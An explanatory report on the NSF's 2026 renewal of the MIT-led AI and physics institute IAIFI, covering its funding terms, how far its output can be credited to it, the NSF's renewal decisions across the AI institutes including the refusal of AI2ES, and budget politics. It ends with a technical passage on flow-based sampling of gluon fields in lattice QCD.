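# The NSF's 2026 renewal of the MIT-led Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI)

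## The institute, the NSF program and the terms of the renewal

On June 4, 2026, MIT announced that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research at universities, had renewed the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI, pronounced "eye-fye") for another five years. The NSF's support rises from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. IAIFI is an MIT-led collaboration of physicists and AI researchers at Boston-area universities. They use AI to do physics, and use physics to build better AI systems and understand why those systems work.

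"Fundamental interactions" are the basic forces of nature, such as gravity and the strong force that binds quarks inside a proton. The institute therefore studies physics at a very wide range of sizes. Some members calculate the structure of protons and nuclei. Others sort particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, search LIGO observatory data for gravitational waves from merging black holes, or study dark matter and the history of the universe.

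### How the institute began

IAIFI's money comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes program (the AI Institutes program), which the NSF leads in partnership with other funders. The agency opened the program in October 2019 with a call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019). The agency wanted teams that would train people and take on larger problems over longer periods than a typical research grant supports. Applicants for a full institute had to choose among six themes, including "AI for Discovery in Physics".

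In the same call, the NSF distinguished foundational AI research from use-inspired research. Foundational research develops theory and methods that do not depend on any field of application. Use-inspired research takes place within a field such as physics and aims to advance both that field and AI. The NSF said it avoided the word "applied" because it wanted more than known techniques carried over to new problems. By that standard, a physicist who gets a sharper measurement by running an ordinary neural network on detector data has done good physics but has not yet met the program's goal of advancing AI as well.

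The NSF announced the winners on August 26, 2020. Harvard Gazette's *National Science Foundation awards $20M to launch artificial-intelligence institute* (2020) reported that IAIFI was one of seven institutes, two of them with funding from the US Department of Agriculture. The Boston proposal won a national competition partly because so many experts in physics and AI already worked in the Boston area. Each of the NSF's own five institutes was to receive roughly $20 million over five years, according to MIT News' *National Science Foundation announces MIT-led Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions*. IAIFI started with 27 senior investigators, 20 of them physicists and seven AI experts. Sixteen were at MIT, eight at Harvard and three at Northeastern and Tufts. Jesse Thaler, a theoretical particle physicist at MIT, became the director.

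The senior group is now slightly smaller, and MIT still has the largest share. IAIFI's *People* lists 23 "Senior Investigators" and, separately, the director and deputy director. Of these 25, 14 are at MIT, five at Harvard, three at Northeastern, two at Tufts and one at Boston University. The institute also has nearly fifty affiliates, mostly established researchers with their own groups, and many postdocs and students. People often move between these grades. Four of Harvard's eight founding researchers are now affiliates, including Demba Ba, who coordinated the AI research at the start. An external advisory board oversees the institute. The members listed on IAIFI's *Advisors* include Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

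### AI for physics and physics for AI

In many parts of physics, the governing equations are known but hard to solve. Physicists have had the equations of the strong force for decades, yet calculating a proton's properties from them takes enormous computing power, and some related calculations are still infeasible. In experimental physics, the difficulty is often the data. The LHC's detectors produce far more than anyone can store, and LIGO's faint signals are hard to separate from noise. AI can help with both problems by speeding up calculations or finding patterns that hand-written rules miss.

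Physicists who use AI need to know when its answers are wrong. In 2020 the institute responded to this concern with a program it called "ab initio AI", after the physicists' term for calculations that start from basic laws. According to the NSF's abstract for the first award, researchers would build physical principles into the AI methods. This was meant to make intractable calculations feasible and let experimenters verify the methods more easily against data they already understood well. The abstract also gives a reason for doing this work in one institute: problems in different branches of physics involve similar prior knowledge and run into similar obstacles, so a solution found in one branch should work in others. The case for an institute rests mostly on that last claim, because if it were false, the NSF could fund the same groups through separate grants and lose little.

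What physics contributes to AI is harder to define. James Halverson, a Northeastern physicist on the institute's board, called this contribution "less expected" in Northeastern Global News' *AI and physics have more in common than you might think*. It includes designing AI systems around physical ideas such as symmetry. It also includes studying AI systems as a physicist would study any complicated object, using simplified models, controlled experiments and approximate theories, in the hope of explaining how the systems learn. IAIFI calls its broader agenda in this area the "physics of AI", meaning the use of physical reasoning, problems and tools to understand and improve AI, and plans to expand this work in the second phase.

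When the institute began, Pulkit Agrawal, an MIT computer scientist and founding member, told MIT News that machine learning had already taken several standard methods from physics, including Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network modeled on statistical physics. These examples make it plausible that physics has more to offer, but they predate IAIFI, so they don't show whether its researchers will find more such methods.

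Four technical ideas come up throughout the institute's work.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the energies of the particles in a collision. The first layer multiplies these by some of its parameters, adds others, and applies a simple nonlinear operation, often replacing every negative number with zero. It passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with its own parameters. Mathematicians write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the parameters. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is useless.

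The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose a network should predict a number y from an input x, and researchers have N examples where they know the right answer. A common loss is the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ]²

The training program computes how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that makes L smaller, and repeats this many thousands of times. If L is the height of the ground and θ is a position on the map, training is a walk downhill. The real map has one dimension for every parameter, often millions or more, and the shape of the ground is poorly understood. Northeastern Global News reported that Robin Walters, a computer scientist at Northeastern and the university's newest member of the institute, studies the geometry of these "loss landscapes".

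A generative model learns a probability distribution and produces new samples from it. For example, a model trained on cat pictures produces new cat pictures. Physicists often want such models because many of their calculations are averages over random configurations of a system. In some problems, the laws of physics give the correct probability of each configuration, up to an overall constant. Physicists can then compare the model's probabilities with the true ones and correct for the difference, which makers of image generators can't do. With this correction, an imperfect model makes the calculation take longer but doesn't make the result wrong.

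Equivariance is the property that transforming a network's input transforms its output in the corresponding way. In symbols, if g is a transformation such as a rotation, then

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

When a molecule rotates by 90 degrees, the forces on its atoms rotate by 90 degrees too. An equivariant network that predicts these forces is built so that its predictions rotate with the molecule for every possible input. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples and may get it only roughly right. A related property, invariance, applies when the output should not change at all, as with the molecule's energy, which is the same whichever way the molecule faces.

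In 2020 Mike Williams, an MIT physicist who was then the institute's deputy director, argued for IAIFI with an example of equivariance. He said that translational symmetry, the principle that the laws of physics are the same from place to place, had "led to dramatic improvements in image recognition". The image-recognition networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the filter's output by the same amount, and the network does not have to learn to recognize a cat separately in each part of the image. The example shows how much learning a symmetry can save, but it is weaker evidence that AI needs physicists, since the engineers who developed these networks drew largely on studies of animal vision.

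### The terms of the award

The renewal is NSF award number 2525568. OpenGrants, a grant database, has a copy of NSF's record, which lists an end date of May 31, 2031. That implies a start date of June 1, 2026, since the award lasts five years. The record lists Thaler as principal investigator, the person responsible to NSF for the work.

Thaler no longer runs the institute, however. At the time of the announcement Thaler was on sabbatical, with Williams as interim director and Phiala Shanahan, an MIT nuclear theorist, as interim deputy. On July 7 MIT named Thaler head of its Laboratory for Nuclear Science from August 1, and Williams became IAIFI's permanent director (Keller, 2026, *Jesse Thaler named director of the Laboratory for Nuclear Science*). Shanahan is now deputy director. The change preserves some continuity, since Thaler, the founding director, now heads the laboratory that hosts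 IAIFI, and Williams has been in the institute's management since 2020.

The renewal provides $4.98 million a year for five years, or $24.9 million in total. The yearly sum is 24.5% higher than the original $4 million. Most, and perhaps all, of the increase makes up for inflation. The US consumer price index rose by about a quarter between August 2020 and August 2025, and prices have kept rising since. In real terms the institute is getting roughly what it got at the start, or slightly less, and the value will shrink again if the yearly sum stays flat until 2031. MIT News used the phrase "expanding a new model for discovery" in its headline, but going by the budget alone, "continuing" would be more accurate.

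The rise could be bigger than it looks because there is a gap between the two awards. The first was due to end in the autumn of 2025, five years after it began, and the new one begins in June 2026. Neither MIT's announcement nor IAIFI's explains the gap. The NSF lets recipients extend an award without new money. If the original $20 million had to last until the end of May 2026, the institute had about $3.5 million a year, and the new $4.98 million a year is an increase of more than 40%. If the NSF supplied bridging funds, the rise is no bigger than it looks.

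The renewal also adds Boston University to the existing partners, MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts. IAIFI's notice credits the addition to Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, a former fellow of the institute who is now an assistant professor at Boston University. Divided equally, the money comes to $1 million a year for each of four universities before the renewal and $0.996 million for each of five after it, so adding a fifth university offsets the whole increase. MIT is the primary awardee and passes money to the others through subawards, according to *IAIFI* by AIVO (the AI Institutes Virtual Organization, which connects the institutes in the program). The universities have not published their shares, but these are surely far from equal, since 14 of the 25 senior people are at MIT and only one is at Boston University. The average per senior investigator rises from about $148,000 a year for 27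 people in 2020 to about $199,000 for 25 now. Neither average shows what anyone receives, because the money also pays for fellows, students, events and staff.

In its abstract for the new award, the NSF still describes IAIFI as an institute of four universities. IAIFI's home page does too, months after the institute announced Boston University as the fifth. Award abstracts tend to follow the proposal, and much of this one repeats the 2020 abstract nearly word for word. The most likely explanation is that Boston University may have joined too late to be included, or that nobody thought to update the text. The announcements from MIT, Northeastern and Tufts all include Boston University, and Mishra-Sharma appears on IAIFI's list of senior investigators. The abstract doesn't show whether Boston University has a formal subaward yet.

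A more important discrepancy concerns the total. The OpenGrants copy gives the award amount as $4,980,000, but MIT and Tufts University's *Renewed NSF Funding for Tufts-Linked AI and Physics Institute* give $4.98 million as the annual figure, and Northeastern Global News reports "nearly $25 million over the next five years". The OpenGrants copy also lists five fund codes containing the digits 2627, 2728, 2829, 2930 and 3031, which look like successive budget years up to the end of the award. Most likely, the NSF has so far obligated (legally committed) only the first year's money and plans to add the rest in stages.

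Other awards in the program work this way. The record for NSF's *AI Institutes Virtual Organization (AIVO)*, a five-year award that began in September 2025, lists an estimated total of $4,990,480, of which NSF had obligated $2,990,983. For the *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning*, the five-year renewal of a sister institute at the University of Texas at Austin, NSF had at first obligated $3.5 million and later increased that to $6.5 million. Both are cooperative agreements, as IAIFI's first award was. Under NSF's definition, the agency is substantially involved in the work under a cooperative agreement, unlike a grant. The contents of NSF's policy guide include a separate heading for "Cooperative Agreement Increments."

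So about $19.9 million of the $24.9 million probably still depends on later decisions. For continuing grants, which are similarly paid in stages, the NSF provides further money only if funds are available and the results so far deserve it. IAIFI's agreement may word this differently, but any award paid in stages carries the same two risks. Congress sets the NSF's budget each year, so an institute that performs well can still lose money if the budget is too small.

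### What the first phase produced, and the problem of credit

IAIFI counts over 300 peer-reviewed papers and over 200 software packages from its first phase. Other researchers have cited the papers more than 27,000 times, according to Northeastern Global News, which took the figure from Google Scholar. That is an average of about 90 citations a paper, although citations are usually concentrated in a few papers. One of the institute's most cited papers, which Halverson worked on, proposes a new design for neural networks. Citations measure attention, and a paper can collect thousands because its idea is right or because it is new and other people want to test it.

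It is harder to tell how much of this output exists because of IAIFI. The first award's $20 million works out to about $67,000 for each of 300 papers. That seems low for research that relies on giant detectors, supercomputers and several people's salaries, and others probably paid for much of it. Papers in these fields often have several funders, each of which can fairly list the same paper among its results. Some of IAIFI's founding investigators already belonged to other NSF-supported centers at MIT, and members had active collaborations with DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Amazon when the institute began.

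The institute's definition of membership adds to the difficulty. Senior investigators, junior investigators and affiliates must all report their IAIFI-related activities to the NSF. "Friends of IAIFI", a looser category, can take part in internal activities but cannot receive NSF money and do not have to report. Affiliates include well-known AI researchers such as Kaiming He and Tommi Jaakkola of MIT, who would have busy research groups even without the institute. If the total of 300 papers draws on those reports, it is a generous count, because it includes whatever many people considered related to IAIFI.

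Some of the work was also under way before the institute existed. On the day of the launch in 2020, Shanahan told MIT News that her group "is developing new provably exact algorithms for theoretical nuclear physics" and that the approach had already led to collaborations with industry. Edo Berger, a Harvard astronomer, was by then relying on machine learning to sort the large volume of data on short-lived flashes in the sky, according to the Harvard Gazette. Researchers like these would have carried on without the institute. IAIFI may have made them faster or more ambitious, or introduced them to people they would not otherwise have met. Berger hoped for such introductions, but their effect is the hardest of these to trace in a publication list.

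Nobody can know what would have happened since 2020 without the institute, so any test of credit has to be modest. A result has a documented link to IAIFI if at least one author was a member when the work was done, or if the authors acknowledge the first award, PHY-2019786. The acknowledgement is better evidence because in it the authors state that the award supported them. Membership shows only that a member took part, which can mean very little in a physics collaboration with hundreds of authors.

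A result that passes this test belongs to IAIFI's record, but the institute didn't necessarily cause it. Evidence that it did would be something the institute clearly supplied, such as an author's salary, a collaboration between physicists and computer scientists that began there, or a method that a member brought from one branch of physics to another. The last would count most, because the institute was created because methods were expected to move between fields.

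## Which AI institutes the NSF renewed, and the budget behind the decisions

The renewal is some evidence of IAIFI's quality, because the NSF's reviewers read plans and progress reports that outsiders have not seen. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the NSF refuses renewals, and why. By June 2026 the agency had decided on all five institutes that the NSF itself funded in 2020. It renewed four and refused one, and the refusal may have had little to do with the science.

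### How an institute gets a second award

The NSF's 2019 call for these institutes, NSF 20-503, made no provision for renewal. It offered awards of $16 million to $20 million over four or five years, with a ceiling of $4 million a year. Each year's support depended on available funds and on a satisfactory review of the institute's research, education, efforts to broaden participation and transfer of knowledge to outside users.

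*NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, summarizes the NSF's advice to institutes seeking renewal. An institute should talk to its NSF program officer in its fourth year. It submits its proposal with its fourth annual review, or by the end of October in its fifth year at the latest. Outside experts review the proposal and may also see the institute's annual evaluation reports. A decision takes about six months.

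This account is secondhand, and Granted gets some other facts about the program wrong, but the award numbers fit its timetable. NSF award numbers normally begin with the last two digits of the fiscal year in which the agency received the proposal. IAIFI's first award, 2019786, came from a proposal due in January 2020. Its renewal, 2525568, puts the proposal in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), roughly the institute's fifth year. AI-ALOE, an adult education institute at Georgia Tech, is a year younger, and its renewal number begins with 26.

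Under the NSF's general policy guide, a renewal proposal must be as complete as a first application, and investigators must report what they did with earlier NSF money. First-phase applicants had 25 pages to describe a research plan with a five-year timeline, along with training, management and other plans. They also had to submit a budget for each year. An institute's renewal proposal probably contains much the same material, plus an account of its work so far.

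Outside reviewers only advise the NSF on which proposals to fund. Under the process in the NSF's 2019 call, three to ten outside experts usually assess a proposal, a program officer makes a recommendation and a division director approves or declines it. The experts apply the agency's two standard criteria, "intellectual merit" (the potential to advance knowledge) and "broader impacts" (the potential to benefit society). For institutes, they also consider, among other things, whether the work advances foundational AI and whether the institute is more than the sum of its parts. In the program's second round, a small group of finalists also had virtual site visits before NSF program directors chose the winners, according to Nextgov's *NSF Adds 11 New AI Research Institutes to Its Collaborative, Nationwide Network* (2021).

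NSF staff can consider things other than the reviews, such as the balance of subjects or the money left in a division's budget. Outsiders can't easily tell when they have, because the agency treats reviews as confidential and sends them only to the principal investigator, without the reviewers' names. The public has not seen the reviews of IAIFI's renewal or any other institute's.

### The institutes of 2020 and 2021

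The NSF announced its first renewal decisions on July 29, 2025, as part of a $100 million investment in five institutes and AIVO, the hub that connects the network. Three of the five dated from 2020, and the NSF described their work. The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML) had worked on diffusion models, which many image generators use. The Institute for Student-AI Teaming (iSAT) had built two AI partners that help groups of schoolchildren work together, and its tools and lessons had benefited more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators. The Molecule Maker Lab Institute (MMLI) had used AI to speed up the discovery and production of molecules for medicine, materials and clean energy.

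| Institute announced in 2020 | Lead university | Subject | What happened after the first award |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFML | Texas at Austin | Theory of machine learning | NSF renewed it in July 2025 |
| iSAT | Colorado Boulder | AI in classrooms | NSF renewed it in July 2025 |
| MMLI | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Chemistry | NSF renewed it in July 2025 |
| IAIFI | MIT | Physics | NSF renewed it in June 2026 |
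| AI2ES | Oklahoma | Weather, climate and oceans | NSF refused to renew it in 2025 |
| AIFS | California, Davis | Food systems | Not among the NSF's renewals; the Department of Agriculture funded it |
| AIFARMS | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Farming | Not among the NSF's renewals; the Department of Agriculture funded it |

The two food and farming institutes, which also appear on the map in NSF's *National AI Research Institutes* (2023), should not count as failures in the renewal rate. Under the 2019 call, the Department of Agriculture used the results of the NSF's peer review but chose and paid for these institutes itself, so a second phase would depend on the department's budget. Their absence from the NSF's list does not mean that the NSF refused to renew them.

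IAIFI was missing from the July 2025 list too. Its proposal number shows that the NSF received the renewal proposal by the end of September 2025, at least eight months before the new award began. That year the NSF told the news site FedScoop that further awards remained possible, "subject to appropriations". Congress settled the agency's 2026 budget in January 2026, and IAIFI's new award started on June 1. The simplest explanation is that the NSF wanted to renew IAIFI but had to wait for the money, which would also explain the gap between the institute's two awards. A late proposal or a long negotiation could have produced the same dates.

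The NSF renewed more institutes in the autumn of 2026, this time from the second round. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Institute for Advances in Optimization (AI4OPT), was among the 11 institutes announced in 2021, as Nextgov reported at the time, but Granted counts it among the original seven. The NSF has renewed four of the five institutes that it funded itself in 2020. Granted puts the record at two out of three because it also leaves out the three renewals of July 2025.

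AI4OPT, led by Georgia Tech, develops AI that finds good solutions to large planning problems, such as running a power grid or a supply chain. On September 4, Tang (2026) reported in *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute* that it had received $20 million through 2031. The University of Southern California's share is $5.6 million, more than double what it received in the first phase. That phase produced more than 250 publications and 12 technology transfers, in which outside users adopted the institute's work. In November, AI4OPT held a planning retreat for the second phase. AI-ALOE was renewed in October for $18.4 million, according to Johnson (2026) in *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*. By the institute's count, its tools had reached more than 50,000 learners in over 500 courses.

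IAIFI's $4.98 million a year is about a quarter more than AI4OPT's $4 million and about a third more than AI-ALOE's $3.68 million. The July 2025 awards also look smaller. Subtracting roughly $5 million for AIVO leaves $95 million for five institutes, an average of $3.8 million a year each if all of them run for five years. The NSF has given no reason for the difference. It may have rated IAIFI's proposal especially highly, or IAIFI may have asked for more.

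Four renewals out of five is a high rate by the NSF's standards. In 2019 the agency was receiving about 55,000 proposals a year and funding about 11,000, or one in five. Institutes up for renewal ought to do better than that, because they have already won one hard competition. But the high rate makes IAIFI's renewal in 2025 and 2026 weaker evidence of distinction than its first award, for which it had to beat rivals in 2020.

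### The refusal of AI2ES

The exception was the AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography, or AI2ES. Seven universities took part, led by the University of Oklahoma, and the first award was about $20 million.

AI2ES built a model that uses data such as air and water temperature to predict when the water off Corpus Christi, Texas, will get cold enough to stun sea turtles. Stunned turtles stop swimming and float to the surface, where boats hit them. The predictions let officials close the bay to boats while rescuers collect the turtles. Amy McGovern, the institute's director, told NPR that good predictions also shorten the closures, which saves hundreds of thousands of dollars. Other projects dealt with hail, hurricanes and poor visibility for cars and planes.

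The NSF emailed McGovern in June 2025 to say that it would not renew the award, according to Riddle's NPR report, *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*. The institute had been expecting another $20 million. Other accounts date the notice to August, but June is more likely because Riddle interviewed McGovern about the moment the email arrived. If so, the NSF told AI2ES shortly before it announced the other renewals. The news became widely known only later, after Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, wrote about it on a blog.

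McGovern told FedScoop in *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that the decision "destroys AI2ES." McGovern's main complaint was that people at seven universities who wouldn't normally work together would now stop collaborating. Philippe Tissot, a co-leader of the institute at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, stressed the loss of training. The award had supported roughly 50 students on that campus, who had given more than 100 presentations as first authors. Ten of the students were recruited directly from a community college.

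The NSF gave FedScoop no specific reason. A spokesperson praised the "pioneering cohort" of early institutes, several of which were reaching the end of their planned awards, and said the agency remained committed to the program. AI2ES did get a one-year "no-cost extension", which lets an institute keep spending what remains of its original award but adds no money. If the extension began when the first award ended, it would have run out around autumn 2026. In early September 2026, Granted described the institute as spending down the extension and preparing to close.

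### Merit, subject matter or money

Reviewers may have thought less of AI2ES's proposal than of the others, and nothing public rules this out. An institute can produce excellent forecasts and still score badly on foundational AI, which the NSF asked reviewers to consider in the original competition. McGovern's disbelief is weak evidence either way, since directors usually believe in their institutes. Gerard, the outside expert whom both NPR and FedScoop interviewed, admired the work. McGovern would have received copies of any reviews and could settle much of the question by publishing them.

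Granted's version of the merit explanation is that the successful institutes had results they could count and proposed a new problem for the second phase. This fits IAIFI and AI4OPT, but Granted doesn't compare their proposals with AI2ES's. AI2ES also had plenty of results to count, including its students and a forecasting tool in use.

There is more direct evidence that the subject mattered. When NPR asked why the program had lost its funding, the White House's Office of Management and Budget said the program had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". The office helps decide how much money agencies get to spend, so its hostility could well have influenced the NSF. AI2ES was also the only one of the five NSF institutes of 2020 with "climate" in its name. The administration had already barred NSF funding for several subjects it disliked, such as environmental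 justice, and had proposed closing the research office of the government's weather and ocean agency.

Still, the statement came months after the email to McGovern and from a different part of the government, so the budget office may have been defending a decision that others made for other reasons. Its description of the institute is also hard to reconcile with the publicly known projects, which were mostly about near-term weather such as hailstorms and cold spells.

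Kevin Johnson, who had recently left a job at the NSF, told NPR that he didn't know why the agency had dropped AI2ES in particular, but that the decision looked like preparation for a smaller budget. The president had proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. Johnson said the threat of cuts "absolutely affected the decision-making" in his division, where program officers had started to hold back spending before Congress had cut anything.

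That would explain why the NSF renewed fewer institutes than it might have, but not why AI2ES was the one it didn't renew. The same summer, the agency funded two new institutes, one for materials science at Cornell and one for AI assistants at Brown. Those awards came from a separate competition, and Capital One and Intel contributed to that year's awards, so the NSF may not have been free to spend that money on AI2ES. Yet after Congress restored most of the budget, the NSF renewed IAIFI, AI4OPT and AI-ALOE, while AI2ES was still winding down.

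The most plausible account combines these explanations. The NSF was frightened and expected to have too little money for every institute, and one that the White House disliked was easy to drop. How that institute's reviews compared with the others' is still unknown. A strong record may not be enough to protect IAIFI in a bad year, though its research on subjects such as quarks and black holes is unlikely to draw objections from the budget office.

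### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

In 2026, Congress provided $8.75 billion for the NSF, more than twice the $3.9 billion the president had requested, so the feared cut did not happen.

Even so, the agency made about 13% fewer grants in physics and about half as many in astronomy. Funding didn't necessarily fall by the same proportions, since the agency can make larger grants or pay for several years at once, but fewer research groups won an award. Many of IAIFI's senior members are physicists and astronomers who would compete for those grants, so a secure five-year award is worth more to them now than it was in 2020.

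For 2027 the president again asked for a deep cut to the NSF's budget, to about $4 billion, with almost $200 million for all of its research centers. The network of AI institutes has grown to 29, and if that sum had to cover them at $4 million a year each, they would need about $116 million, more than half of it. The Department of Agriculture and other partners pay for some of the 29, which would reduce the NSF's share. But the NSF also has other centers to support, and several of these are more expensive. It is putting $90 million over five years into three new Science and Technology Centers, or $6 million a year each, and has promised eight quantum research institutes a total of more than $290 million, an average of about $36 million each.

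Congress ignored the president's request for 2026 and could do so again for 2027. Its decision matters to IAIFI well before the award ends in 2031. If the NSF is paying the institute in yearly stages, as its record implies, the second stage probably has to come out of the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026.

A group that wants to start a new AI institute is in a worse position than any existing institute, because no new competition is open and the NSF is, for now, choosing among the institutes it already has. As of November 19, 2026, the NSF still described its old competition on the program's web page, with themes in astronomy, materials research and "strengthening AI". It issued that call in August 2023 and planned the awards for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

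The NSF remains interested in AI and invests over $700 million a year in it, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*, which used to be about "artificial intelligence". Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, directed the change of name. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but the NSF now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the whole field, and says it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s. The new term has not changed what the agency funds, and the institutes keep "AI" in their names.

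IAIFI's $4.98 million is about 0.7% of that $700 million. All 29 institutes, at $4 million each, would come to about 17%, and the NSF's own share is lower because partners also contribute.

### Institutes or individual grants

People in science policy have long argued about whether even 17% is too much, and whether the money should go to individual researchers and small groups instead. At IAIFI, that would mean splitting the whole budget among the senior investigators, with nothing left for shared fellows or events.

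McGovern argues from experience that large awards produce a synergy between institutions that grants to one or two researchers can't. The NSF gave a similar reason when it opened the program. Gerard adds that such a group is slow to build and hard to replace. Research on tornado and flash flood warnings takes years to get going, so an agency that lets a working team break up can't quickly fund a new one.

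Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi is not in the top tier of American research universities, and Tissot said that big grants typically go to larger places. But it got a share of a big grant as a partner in AI2ES. An institute can thus concentrate money in one project while spreading it across more kinds of university, which the NSF said in 2019 that it wanted. This argument gives little support for funding IAIFI, whose five universities are all in the Boston area and include two of the richest in the world.

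On the other side, Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied university researchers in Canada who held government grants in three fields of science. They compared each researcher's funding with several measures of impact, such as papers and citations. Researchers with more money had somewhat more impact, but less per dollar. Fortin and Currie concluded that funders would do better to support many researchers than to concentrate on a supposed elite.

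Another worry is that a funder who gives everything to large teams might get steady progress but fewer new ideas. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a paper as disrupting its field if later authors cited it but not the earlier work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if later authors cited both. Small teams tended to disrupt their fields, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

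Neither study directly compares institutes with individual grants. Fortin and Currie looked at the size of a researcher's grant, but an institute spreads its award over dozens of people, many of whom have other funding. Wu and colleagues looked at how many people wrote a paper, and IAIFI can fund a paper by two people as easily as one by two hundred. The results are a fair reason to doubt that a bigger award automatically produces better science. They are less useful for judging whether an institute does what it is supposed to do, which is to get a physicist and a computer scientist working on a problem that neither would have taken on alone.

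## Generating quark and gluon field samples with neural networks

Phiala Shanahan's group at MIT has worked with machine-learning researchers, several of them at DeepMind, to train neural networks that produce random samples of the field that binds quarks inside a proton, a calculation known for requiring a great deal of computing. The networks have not replaced the standard method in any state-of-the-art calculation. The group has since found another use for them, and in 2026 it reduced the computing needed for one measurement by a factor of about eight.

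### Quantum chromodynamics on a grid

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force. Quarks interact by exchanging gluons, and gluons also interact with each other. At very high energies the force is weak enough for physicists to calculate its effects by successive approximations. Inside a proton it is too strong for that, so they use lattice QCD, which replaces continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid of points.

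The gluon field sits on the links between neighboring points. Each link carries a 3×3 matrix of complex numbers that belongs to a set called SU(3) and takes eight real numbers to specify. A configuration assigns a matrix to every link. It consists of 8,192 real numbers on a tiny grid with four points in each direction (a 4⁴ lattice), and more than four million on a 16³×32 lattice.

Every configuration U has an action S(U), a single number that physicists can compute from the field. After a mathematical step that treats time as imaginary, the theory gives each configuration a probability proportional to exp(−S), and a prediction is an average over all of them:

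⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(U) exp(−S(U)) dU

Here O is the quantity of interest and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The integral has millions of variables, too many to compute directly, so physicists draw many configurations with the right probabilities and average O over them. The statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

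Physicists usually draw field configurations with a Markov chain, which makes each new configuration by changing the last one. In Hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC), the standard method for QCD, the computer treats the field like a set of moving particles. It gives them random momenta, follows their motion for a short time, and then accepts or rejects the result as the next configuration. Successive configurations resemble each other, and the autocorrelation time is roughly the number of steps needed to get a nearly independent one.

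This becomes a problem on fine grids. To make real-world predictions, physicists have to repeat the calculation at smaller and smaller grid spacings a and extrapolate to zero. As a shrinks, a proton covers more grid points, but each update still works locally, so a change takes more steps to spread across the proton. This effect is called critical slowing down, and it makes the number of steps per independent sample grow roughly as a⁻ᶻ, where z depends on the algorithm and the quantity being calculated. If z is 2, halving the spacing quadruples the number of steps, on a grid with 16 times as many points.

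The worst case is usually the topological charge, a whole number that describes how the field twists. To change it, the chain has to pass through very improbable configurations, so on a fine grid the chain can get stuck at one value and never reach the true distribution.

### From random numbers to a field

In *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory*, Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan (2019) proposed drawing every configuration from scratch instead of modifying the last one. Their method uses a normalizing flow, a generative model that gives the exact probability density of each sample it produces.

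The computer first draws a list of random numbers z from a simple distribution r(z), such as a bell curve for each number. An invertible neural network f then turns z into a field, φ = f(z). Ordinary networks are not invertible, so the 2019 design uses "coupling layers". Each layer splits the numbers into two halves, leaves one half alone, and uses it to decide how to rescale and shift the other:

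φₐ = zₐ

φ_b = z_b · exp(s(zₐ)) + t(zₐ)

Here s and t are ordinary neural networks. Given φ, the computer can read off zₐ, calculate s and t again, and solve for z_b without inverting either network. The next layer changes the other half, and many layers together can turn a simple distribution into a complicated one.

The density of the output follows from how much f stretches the space. Suppose f doubles a single number. The samples then spread over twice the range, and the density at each point falls by half. For many numbers at once, the change-of-variables formula is

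q(φ) = r(z) / |det(∂f/∂z)|

The determinant is the factor by which f stretches a small volume around z. Computing it for a large field would normally take far too long, but for a coupling layer it is just the product of the factors exp(s).

Training brings the model density q close to the target p = exp(−S)/Z. The loss is the average of log q(φ) + S(φ) over samples from the model. The S term favors probable fields, while the log q term keeps the model from producing only the same few. The loss reaches its minimum, −log Z, exactly when q equals p. Training needs no existing QCD configurations, which matters because they take so much computation to generate.

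### Why an imperfect network still gives exact results

No trained flow matches the target perfectly, so Albergo and his co-authors correct for the difference by giving each sample a weight, w = exp(−S)/q. The model produces configurations with large weights too rarely and those with small weights too often.

They then build a Markov chain in which the flow's samples are proposals. Suppose the chain is at U and the flow proposes U′. The distribution p stays fixed if, on average, moves from U to U′ are as frequent as moves back. Since the flow proposes U′ with density q(U′) wherever the chain is, this condition reads

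p(U) q(U′) A(U→U′) = p(U′) q(U) A(U′→U)

where A is the probability of accepting a move. By definition p = w·q/Z. Substituting this and dividing both sides by q(U)q(U′)/Z leaves

w(U) A(U→U′) = w(U′) A(U′→U)

The rule A = min(1, w_new/w_old) satisfies this, because both sides equal the smaller of the two weights. The unknown constant Z cancels. If the current configuration has weight 2 and the proposed one has weight 0.5, the chain accepts with probability 0.5/2, or 25%. It would always accept the reverse move, and 2 × 0.25 equals 0.5 × 1. After a rejection, the chain counts the current configuration again.

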